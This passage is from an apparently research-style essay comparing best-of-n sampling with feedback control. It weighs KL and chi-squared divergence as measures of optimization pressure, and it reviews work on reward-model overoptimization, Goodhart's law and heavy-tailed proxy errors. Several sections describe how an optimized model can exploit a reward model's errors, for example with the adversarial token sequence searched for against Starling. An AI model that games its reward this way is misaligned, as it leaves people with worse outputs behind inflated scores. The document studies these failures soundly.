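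A theorem about a different use of samples, importance sampling, gives a similar number. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by weighting samples from another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence. Here this is $e^{49.5}$, or about $3\times10^{21}$. The margin depends on how much the log-ratio varies from path to path, which for the thermostat is about 12 nats, so the true requirement could be anywhere from about $10^{16}$ to $10^{27}$ unheated rooms.

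Accuracy can still improve slowly past the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, finds that part of the error bound shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of samples, so reducing that part tenfold takes ten thousand times as many samples.

However, a tenant only needs the room to be as comfortable as the thermostat would make it, not to have the same exact distribution of temperature paths. About one unheated room in a million has a mean squared error of 1 or less over 100 hours, so the best of a million rooms would do about as well as the thermostat. A million is a tiny fraction of $10^{22}$, even though the average error is the same.

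The thermostat keeps the room near its target by cancelling the whole error every hour, and the room then receives the full force of the weather. In the lucky rooms, the weather is calmer than usual and happens to cancel about 38% of the present error each hour. According to the formula from Kappen and colleagues, this is the least improbable way to keep the variance at 1. It takes 0.121 nats per hour, about a quarter of the thermostat's 0.495. The thermostat can't do the same because a heater can't make the weather calmer.

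The thermostat's record scores about 20 percentile bits, because the baseline has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a record at least as good. The path KL is larger, at 71 bits. At a single moment, the percentile score is the larger of the two, at 4.57 bits compared with 2.61 bits of KL divergence.

### Selecting one step at a time

A computer simulation of the room can use a method between the two. Each hour, it generates three or four possible next temperatures from the present one, keeps the closest to the target, and continues from there. By the usual best-of-n formula, choosing among three candidates moves the distribution by 0.432 nats and choosing among four moves it by 0.636, on either side of the thermostat's 0.495. Over 100 hours, the simulation needs 300 or 400 samples instead of $10^{22}$.

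Three choices at each of 100 steps make about $5\times10^{47}$ possible routes. The simulation does not have to generate most of them, because each hour it drops two thirds of the candidates and does not simulate them any further. A sampler of whole paths scores each path only at the end, even if the room went wrong in the second hour.

This affects how we should read KL divergence as a measure of search effort. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) starts from an agent that samples at random until it hits a target, like the sampler that writes drafts until one passes. It requires the measure of effort to add up when the agent narrows the possibilities in stages, and shows that the measure must then be proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of samples. Suppose a target has two parts, each with a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that can check only complete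 attempts needs a million samples on average, while one that can check the first part, keep it, and then search for the second needs 2,000. The measure is 13.8 nats in both cases, so it predicts the number of samples only for the agent that can't check its progress.

*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) gives each decision in a sequence its own resource parameter, which can stand for the number of samples drawn before taking the best. Like the simulation, this keeps the samples at each step separate, which a single total for the whole path would not do.

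The simulation also controls the temperature better than the thermostat does. With three candidates per hour, its error has a standard deviation of about 0.5 degrees, half the thermostat's, at a slightly lower KL divergence. With two candidates, the standard deviation is still below 0.9 degrees, at only 0.193 nats per hour. Each candidate already includes the next hour's weather, so the simulation can reject candidates with bad weather. This isn't possible in a real building, where each hour happens only once. The thermostat has to act before the weather arrives. Todorov notes the same limit for continuous systems such as this one, where a control action can shift the distribution of next states but can't change its shape.

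### Selecting a letter block by block

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced **blockwise best-of-n**, in which a language model writes several versions of the next block of text, such as a paragraph, keeps the best one, and continues from it. Because unfinished text can't be scored directly, they trained a prefix scorer, a model that predicts the final score from the text so far.

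Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of blockwise selection is at most the best-of-n formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. For a letter written in four blocks, with one of sixteen versions selected for each block, the bound is 7.3 nats. The model writes as much text as it would for ordinary best-of-16, but choosing among whole letters would require about 4,200 drafts to reach 7.3 nats.

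Mudgal and colleagues first tested the method with reply length as the score, since length is easy to measure exactly. Choosing the best of six versions of each block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete replies. The formulas fit this result if a reply has about three blocks, because three rounds of best-of-6 come to 2.88 nats and one round of best-of-50 comes to 2.93.

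The results were weaker when the goal was a helpful and harmless reply. Blockwise selection clearly beat the reinforcement-learning methods but didn't match best-of-n with complete replies at the same KL divergence. One likely reason is that the prefix scorer agreed with human preferences only about 63% of the time on complete replies from a test set, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model. Shorter blocks generally lowered the win rate for a given divergence. In the length experiment, a second prefix scorer with much noisier predictions did markedly worse when choosing between blocks.

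This problem doesn't arise in the simulated room because its present temperature is all that matters for its future, so choosing the candidate closest to the target also helps in later hours. In a letter, an opening paragraph can look excellent and still leave no good way to continue. Frequent selection saves samples only if the scorer can measure progress before the end.

### The same KL divergence, very different control

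A broken heater that always pushes the temperature up by 0.995 degrees per hour also has a path KL of $0.995^2/2$, or 0.495 nats per hour. Over 100 hours it scores 49.5 nats, the same as the thermostat. If the rule for the room held at any temperature, the heater would eventually make the room 199 degrees too hot. Path KL measures how far a machine moves the room from its usual behaviour, and the calculation doesn't use the target temperature.

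Path KL is also a poor guide when both machines have the right target. A gentler thermostat could correct 29% of the error each hour, which gives a variance of 2 instead of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees. Its path KL is 0.083 nats per hour, a sixth of the original thermostat's. Letting the variance rise to 10, or a standard deviation of 3.2 degrees, lowers the path KL to 0.011 nats per hour. Most of the original 0.495 nats therefore comes from reducing the standard deviation by the last degree or so.

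### Information per hour

We can also measure the thermostat by how much its sensor has to tell it. Suppose the sensor is imperfect, the variance just before a reading is $D$, and the reading leaves an uncertainty with variance $\Delta$. The thermostat cancels the part of the error that it knows about, so the next hour's variance is $0.995^2\Delta+1$. To hold the variance at $D$, the reading has to bring $\Delta$ down to $(D-1)/0.995^2$. For normal distributions, such a reading supplies

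$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{D}{\Delta}=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.995^2D}{D-1}\text{ bits}.$$

*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) gives a general lower bound on the information needed to achieve a given cost. For a single normally distributed variable, the bound equals this expression. Like Cao and Feito, Kostina and Hassibi count only what each action newly reveals, and they call the total **directed information**. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) uses the same quantity because it measures cause and effect only from observation to action.

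| Variance held | Bits per hour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 1.1 | 1.72 |
| 1.001 | 4.98 |
| 1 | infinite |

The original thermostat is in the bottom row. It needs an exact temperature reading, because any error in the reading would add to the next hour's error. Accepting a variance of 2 lowers the information required to about half a bit per hour, and the room still varies only a seventh as much as an unheated one.

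These are lower limits, and a real sensor that sends whole bits may need more. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) notes that no one knows whether a real communication scheme can reach the minimum exactly. For long-running control of a single variable, the best guarantee it cites is within about 1.75 bits per step of the minimum.

Of two controllers that hold the same variance, the one with the lower information rate can have the higher path KL. The gentle thermostat holds the variance at 2 with 0.083 nats of path KL per hour, but its information rate is infinite because it reads the temperature exactly and bases each push on the reading. A thermostat that holds the same variance with 0.49 bits per hour has to cancel all the error it can detect, and its pushes average 0.49 nats by the $u^2/2$ formula.

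The table lists the original thermostat's scores and adds the information rate for a variance of 2. The last column gives the reason each row differs from the one above.

| Scale | Thermostat | Closest sampler | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reduction, one moment | Tenfold, or 3.32 bits | Best of 16 rooms | |
| KL divergence, one moment | 1.81 nats, or 2.61 bits | Best of 16 rooms | KL divergence compares whole distributions, while error reduction compares only their widths |
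| Percentile bits, one moment | 4.57 bits | Best of 13 rooms | Near-perfect temperatures earn a lot of extra credit |
| Win rate, one moment | 93.7% | Best of 15 rooms | Only being closer counts, not how much closer |
| Percentile bits, 100 hours | About 20 bits | Best of a million complete paths | One room has to stay close to the target for the whole period |
| Path KL, 100 hours | 49.5 nats, or 71 bits | Best of $10^{22}$ complete paths | The thermostat's way of correcting errors is less likely to occur by chance than its average error |
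| Path KL, each hour | 0.495 nats | Best of 3 or 4 next steps | Selecting every hour makes the numbers of samples add up instead of multiplying |
| Information rate | Infinite, or 0.49 bits per hour at a variance of 2 | 1.58 bits per hour to choose among 3 next steps | This counts what the machine learns, not how it changes the temperature |

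## Does equal KL divergence mean equal pressure on a proxy?

Two optimizers that start from the same baseline and reach the same KL divergence have moved their outputs equally far by that measure. They may not put equal pressure on a proxy, though, so the divergence alone may not predict how badly each will go wrong. The original experiment on this question compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, and the two had very different effects at the same divergence.

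### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimization against a proxy continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), labelled the better reply in each of about 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

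They then optimized the replies of a small version of GPT-3 against a proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The other was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the language model step by step to make high-scoring replies more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

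If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

An unoptimized reply scores 0 on average. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores.

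Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement-learning formula less near the start, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at best-of-32 (2.5 nats), the formula would predict no gain from best-of-60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at $e$ times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. At twice its peak distance, reinforcement learning still has 61% of its maximum gain, whereas best-of-n has none. Multiplying one method's KL divergence by a constant therefore can't make the two curves match.

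These smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of a hundred was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model evidently scores some answers oddly too, and the experiment doesn't measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

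### Why reinforcement learning used more KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. This is partly because the divergence builds up differently in the two methods. Doubling n never adds more than 0.69 nats, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model. Each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended. If all the steps go the same way, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to their number, and the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of that distance, as it does for two bell curves of equal width. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew approximately as the square of the number of steps when they trained without a penalty on it.

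This explains how training can reach a large divergence, but not why each nat achieves so little. For that, suppose our scoring program gives letters whole-number marks, so that many different letters share each mark. The divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{letters})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{marks})+\text{average KL among letters with equal marks}.$$

Best-of-n selects using only the marks. If it breaks ties at random, the second part is zero, so all of its divergence comes from changing the marks. Training can also change behavior that doesn't affect the marks. Suppose it gives the model twenty independent habits of this kind, each something the model used to do half the time and now always does, such as ending with "Kind regards". Each habit adds $\ln 2$ nats. The total of 13.9 nats is more than the whole divergence of best-of-60,000, but it doesn't raise the marks.

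Gao and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. Some changes to a model add KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. They conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization done by different algorithms.

They still found KL divergence useful within a single method. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

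The divergences for best-of-n came from the usual formula, which can greatly overestimate divergence for short answers such as "A sponge". Correcting them would make reinforcement learning look even less efficient compared with best-of-n.

### Proxy score as the common axis

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence. This fits the split above, because a habit that doesn't affect the proxy score still adds to the divergence.

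The match wasn't perfect. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. One possible reason is that training, unlike best-of-n, can change the mix of letters that have the same proxy score, and the gold model may score some of those letters higher than others.

The proxy score was also a worse predictor of the gold score than KL divergence when Gao and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with penalties of different sizes on KL divergence. At a given divergence, the runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in gold scores. Predictions based on the proxy score would therefore have been too high for these runs, whereas KL divergence predicted the gold score well. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

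So the proxy score is a better guide than KL divergence for comparing best-of-n with PPO, but a worse one for comparing PPO runs with different penalties. The proxy score also has the units problem described in the first section.

PPO is a training method that uses feedback by scoring the model's replies and adjusting the model in response. But the trained model writes each reply without a sensor that reads the score so far or a controller that corrects the rest, so PPO isn't a feedback controller in the sense used here. The experiment shows that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing two optimizers, but it doesn't test feedback control.

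### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer training methods learn from human preferences directly, without first building a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the constraint on KL divergence. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against summaries from the dataset.

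Quality again tended to rise and then fall as the divergence grew. With loose constraints, the best results came after only a quarter of one pass through the training data. At the same constraint setting, IPO generally ended with a lower divergence than the other two methods, and its quality was less prone to fall later. The smallest model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones, and its quality began to fall almost immediately.

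The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The difference in shape between the two original curves may therefore be hard to detect in other experiments. It is weaker evidence against a common scale than the difference in how much KL each method needed.

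### The size of the preference dataset

A given KL divergence can also be safe with one proxy and excessive with another. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that includes the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy. If gold scores are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the optimizer may use at most $K$ nats, then

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

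The first term in the minimum is the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ ceiling from earlier. The second reflects the limited number of replies in the comparisons. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ replies, and only a fraction $p$ of those are possible answers to any given prompt. The optimizer has no information about the other replies, so at best it can pick the winner among roughly $2pM$ candidates. The logarithm comes from applying the earlier $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ bound on the best of $n$ Gaussian scores with $n \approx 2pM$.

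Suppose $p$ is 1%. The second term is 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000. An optimizer that uses 5 nats has gone well past what the proxy with 600 comparisons can support, but is still within the limit for the other proxy. Two best-of-n samplers with the same n could therefore be on opposite sides of their peaks. A dataset five hundred times larger raises the ceiling on the gain only from 2.3 standard deviations to 4.2.

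Aouad and colleagues also prove that one way of choosing comparisons comes close to this limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. As the budgets grow, the gain stays within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy size, they trained ten versions on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, tried many values of n, and recorded each version's highest average gold score. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the same replies to favour high proxy scores.

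The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score the formula $a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the tests with noisy labels, about a third of the comparison labels contradicted the gold scores.

| Proxy size and labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion, exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion, exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |
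| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fits much worse, but growth in proportion to $\ln M$ is harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy, it scores 0.990 with exact labels and fits slightly better than the proposed law with noisy labels. Statistical tests favour the proposed law for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

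The close agreement between best-of-n and tilting isn't strong evidence that KL divergence works as a measure of pressure across optimizers. Both methods choose from the same 8,192 replies using only the proxy score, and theory already predicts similar behavior. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a language model against the proxy, so their tilting couldn't produce the irrelevant changes in behavior that can add to KL divergence in reinforcement learning. They also compared peak scores at the best n and the best amount of tilt, which tests the effect of $M$ more directly than the effect of $K$.

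The dataset also became more varied as it grew. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The theoretical limit also levels off as $K$ increases, whereas the gold score in experiments eventually falls. The ideal proxy in the proof gives each reply its expected gold score based on all the comparisons, so choosing replies with higher proxy scores can't lower the gold score on average. A trained reward model can make worse estimates, so the law describes how much improvement the data could support, not how quickly a real proxy fails.

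### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which appeared earlier as one of the other measures of the distance that best-of-n moves. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r$ under the baseline. If we measure both gains in baseline standard deviations, their theorem says

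$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

We can prove it by writing the standardized proxy score as $r$ times the standardized true reward plus an error. The error averages zero under the baseline, is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average of any quantity by at most its baseline standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The error therefore contributes at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain, and the rest is $r$ times the true gain.

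KL divergence can't give a similar guarantee, as in the earlier power-law example, because a correlation limits the variance of the error but not how heavy its tail is. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster when an optimizer makes rare outputs common. Suppose 1% of an optimizer's letters are nonsense that it produces $e^{10}$ times as often as the baseline does. These letters contribute 0.1 nats to the KL divergence but about 220 to the chi-squared divergence.

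For best-of-16 with Gaussian proxy scores, the proxy gain is 1.77 standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is 7.3. If the correlation is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66 standard deviations, and this guarantee disappears at just under 60 drafts. If the correlation is 0.5, there is no guarantee even at 16 drafts. These are worst-case bounds, and the true gain can be much larger. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, for example, the true gain from best-of-16 is 1.59 standard deviations.

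Using chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence can also reverse the ranking of two optimizers. As we saw, a tilted distribution with the same proxy gain as best-of-16 has a lower KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is about 22, compared with 7.3 for best-of-16. Best-of-16 never makes a letter more than sixteen times as likely, while tilting has no such limit when scores are Gaussian. So which of the two applies more pressure depends on the divergence we choose, even though both reach the same proxy score.

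### Measuring where a controller ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a second change that matters more for control. They penalize differences between the optimized policy's and the baseline's **occupancy measures**, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Researchers usually penalize only differences in how the two policies choose actions in the same state. The two comparisons are the same for a model that writes one letter and stops, but small differences in a controller's actions can add up to a large difference in the state it reaches.

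The broken heater in the previous section is an extreme example. It has the same path KL as the good thermostat but badly overheats the room. If we compare only the temperatures each machine eventually produces, the KL divergence from the unheated room is 1.81 nats for the thermostat and about 198 nats for the broken heater. The chi-squared divergence is 6.1 for the thermostat, close to that of best-of-14, and more than $10^{171}$ for the broken heater.

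One experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues uses feedback control in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy monitors blood glucose and decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy puts too much weight on saving insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can stay close to the baseline's actions while glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

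They trained policies on the proxy with each kind of penalty and chose the best strength for each. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
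| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from measuring occupancy instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In a pandemic simulation, the best occupancy penalty used KL divergence. In language model training, chi-squared gave a slightly higher median score than KL (16.94 versus 16.81), but the KL results varied between runs by more than that difference.

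These results support occupancy as a way to keep a controller from exploiting its proxy. They don't show that a controller and a sampler with equal chi-squared divergence put equal pressure on it, because the experiments compare penalties during training and don't include best-of-n. (*Correlated Proxies* has already led to further work on training methods, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).)

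### A controller and best-of-n on the same axis

As of December 2026, no study seems to have compared a feedback controller with best-of-n at equal KL divergence and checked both against a separate measure of true quality. But researchers have recently built suitable controllers for language models. Most of these controllers use activation steering, which pushes a network's output toward some property by changing the numbers inside the network as it runs.

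*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that several common steering methods are equivalent to proportional feedback, so they leave the same kind of steady error as the proportional thermostat. It proposes adding the other standard terms of an industrial controller. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) sets a target for an internal signal, keeps a running average of the error, and makes steering more likely at the next token when the signal has stayed below the target. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. In one example, it steers toward twice the initial height. It adjusts the steering to the robot's situation because constant steering often interferes with the task.

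An earlier comparison, by Mudgal and colleagues in 2023, had most of the necessary parts. It plotted reward against KL divergence for best-of-n, three training methods, and a decoder that uses a prefix scorer to adjust each token in response to the text so far. That decoder is close to a feedback controller. But the comparison used the upper bound from the usual formula as the KL divergence for best-of-n, while it controlled the decoder's divergence through the strength of the prefix scorer.

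*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest recent comparison, but on reward alone. It tested best-of-1,024 against RE-Control, which reads a language model's internal state at each token and adds a correction to increase the predicted final reward. Best-of-1,024 had a higher average reward in all twelve combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. In one, the averages were −2.38 for best-of-1,024 and −9.28 for RE-Control.

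The experiment doesn't compare RE-Control and best-of-1,024 at equal KL divergence. Kanai and colleagues estimate that RE-Control diverges from the original model by only 0.172 nats, based on a test with 100 prompts. They give no estimate for best-of-n because their estimation method needs a probability for each next token, which best-of-n doesn't define. The usual formula puts best-of-1,024 at up to 5.93 nats from the distribution that supplied its samples. By the same formula, best-of-2 would be comparable to RE-Control, at up to 0.193 nats. The experiment therefore shows that best-of-1,024 gets more reward than a controller that stays very close to the original model, but not that selection gets more reward per nat.

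Their own method, AISP, combines ideas from control and selection. In each of 32 rounds, it adds random disturbances to the model's internal state, generates 32 complete replies, and shifts the next round's disturbances toward those that earned high rewards. It then returns the best of all 1,024 replies. AISP adapts a method for controlling vehicles and robots, but unlike a real vehicle, it can start over each round. With only one round and a temperature approaching zero, AISP becomes best-of-n.

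AISP gives further evidence against using KL divergence as a measure of pressure. Kanai and colleagues estimated a divergence of 19.3 nats and an average reward of −2.12 with one setting, and 140.9 nats and −2.15 with another. The proxy score was therefore almost the same despite a sevenfold increase in KL divergence. These estimates are rough because they use one reply per prompt and describe the model after the final shift but before the last step of choosing the best reply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also adapt a control method to writing in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*. Their system generates several continuations, saves the parts that score well, and uses them as intermediate goals in the next round.

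Kanai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare replies from AISP and best-of-n, which gives a partial check on the proxy. In the combination where AISP raised the average reward from −2.38 to −1.39, GPT-4 preferred AISP's replies 51% of the time and best-of-n's 42% of the time. They didn't report this comparison for RE-Control, so it isn't known whether the controller's smaller gain in reward would have held up better.

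## How do selection and control fail when the measurement is imperfect?

Suppose the true quality of single drafts varies with a standard deviation of 10 marks, and the scoring program adds a random error with the same standard deviation, unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring of sixteen drafts will then score 25.0 marks above an average draft but be only 12.5 marks better. The program overrates and underrates drafts equally often, but the winner is usually one it overrated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

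This is a mild case of **Goodhart's law**, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. A thermostat with a faulty sensor also fails, and the arithmetic is partly the same.

### How much of the gain is real

Let $G$ be a draft's true quality and $X$ the scorer's error, both measured from their averages, so that the mark is $M=G+X$. We want the fraction $k$ that makes $G-kM$ uncorrelated with $M$:

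$$\mathrm{Cov}(G-kM,\,M)=\mathrm{Var}(G)-k\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)\big)=0,$$

which gives

$$k=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If quality and error both follow normal distributions, $G-kM$ is also independent of $M$. The sampler selects using only $M$, so the average of $G-kM$ stays at zero after selection, and the average true gain is $k$ times the average gain in marks. If quality and error have equal variances, $k$ is one half.

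*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart and considers it unavoidable with any inexact measure. More selection doesn't make it worse. Best-of-1,000 gains 45.8 marks on the proxy and 22.9 in true quality, which is still half. But the correlation between marks and quality does weaken among the drafts that pass. It is 0.71 for all drafts, only 0.36 for those with marks in the top sixteenth, and approaches zero as selection becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign, because quality keeps rising even though the marks become less useful for telling which of the remaining drafts is better.

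They also allow the error to depend on quality. If the covariance between the two is $c$, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2c}.$$

The gain in true quality per mark gained on the proxy can exceed 1. If a scorer adds only 5 marks for each 10-mark improvement in quality, its errors are negatively correlated with quality, and each mark gained on the proxy corresponds to two marks of true improvement.

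*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule. But if $k$ is the same for every draft, Bayes' rule only lowers the estimate of how good the winner is, and the same draft still wins. Bayes' rule can change which draft wins when some marks are more reliable than others. A draft 20 marks above average in a style where $k$ is 0.3 has an expected true advantage of 6 marks. A draft 12 marks above average in a style where $k$ is 0.8 has an expected true advantage of 9.6 marks, so it is the better choice.

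### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and marks have no upper limit. The scorer's errors follow a power law: the chance of an error above $x$ marks is $x^{-2.5}$ for $x\ge1$. The standard deviation of the errors is only 1.5 marks, and the correlation between marks and quality is 0.999. The table shows what happens if the sampler sends the first draft whose mark reaches a threshold.

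| Share of drafts that pass | KL divergence (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 50 |
| 1 in 70 | 4.2 | 98.6 |
| 1 in 1,700 | 7.4 | 93 |
| 1 in 66,000 | 11.1 | 71 |
| 1 in 28 million | 17.1 | 52 |

To get a mark of 1,000, a perfect draft needs an error of 900 and a worthless draft needs an error of 1,000, which is about three quarters as likely under this power law. Such a high mark is therefore only weak evidence of quality. If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, quality levels off at 98.5 as the threshold rises. With normal errors, quality keeps rising toward 100.

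The example is adapted from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which calls the plateau weak Goodhart and the fall strong Goodhart. As a rough limit for power-law errors, the paper suggests that selecting a fraction smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between marks and quality. The limit is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. It is cautious in this example, since it would stop selection at the top 5%, before quality peaks. Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if true quality has an even heavier tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses this condition to separate useful optimization from weak and strong Goodhart.

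*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that quality returns to its baseline for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. The theorem requires the error to be independent of quality and to have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. It also requires that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The proof divides drafts by true quality. Extremely good drafts are too rare to matter, and drafts that combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error are rarer than ordinary drafts with an enormous error. Among the ordinary drafts, the error's tail is so flat that passing the threshold hardly depends on quality.

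In the table, the return to baseline takes many nats, but as we saw earlier, an optimizer can raise a power-law score enormously with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible with any heavy-tailed score. The optimizer raises the total probability of marks above some very high mark $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average mark, while the divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows. With our scorer, $c=10$ and $t$ equal to a million, the average mark rises by about 17 at a divergence of 0.0002 nats. The letters with marks above $t$ are of ordinary quality, so average quality stays at 50.

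Best-of-n would need far too many drafts to exploit such errors, but a trained model could in principle learn to produce the letters if it discovered them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model's scores for random text were roughly normal. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to text written by a language model, but it was unclear whether its scores for random text were heavy-tailed. They also searched for a token sequence that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best one they found in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. This is reassuring about exploits of these models that need little KL divergence, though the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

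### When the errors depend on quality

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which is puzzling if reward models have thin-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of quality, because the features that make a reward model overrate a reply may also make the reply worse.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors have no heavy tails and no bias at any level of quality. Drafts within one standard deviation of average quality get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other drafts get exact marks. Extreme marks then go almost entirely to the middling drafts. As selection gets stricter, the true gain approaches one standard deviation, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better drafts within the middling range are more likely to get high marks. With independent errors, the gain would grow without limit.

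Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case where strict selection is worse than none. The drafts' average quality is 1, and the error in the mark for a draft of quality $g$ averages $1+1/g$, so the worst drafts tend to get the largest errors. Sending only drafts with marks above 10 lowers the average quality of the drafts sent to about 0.12.

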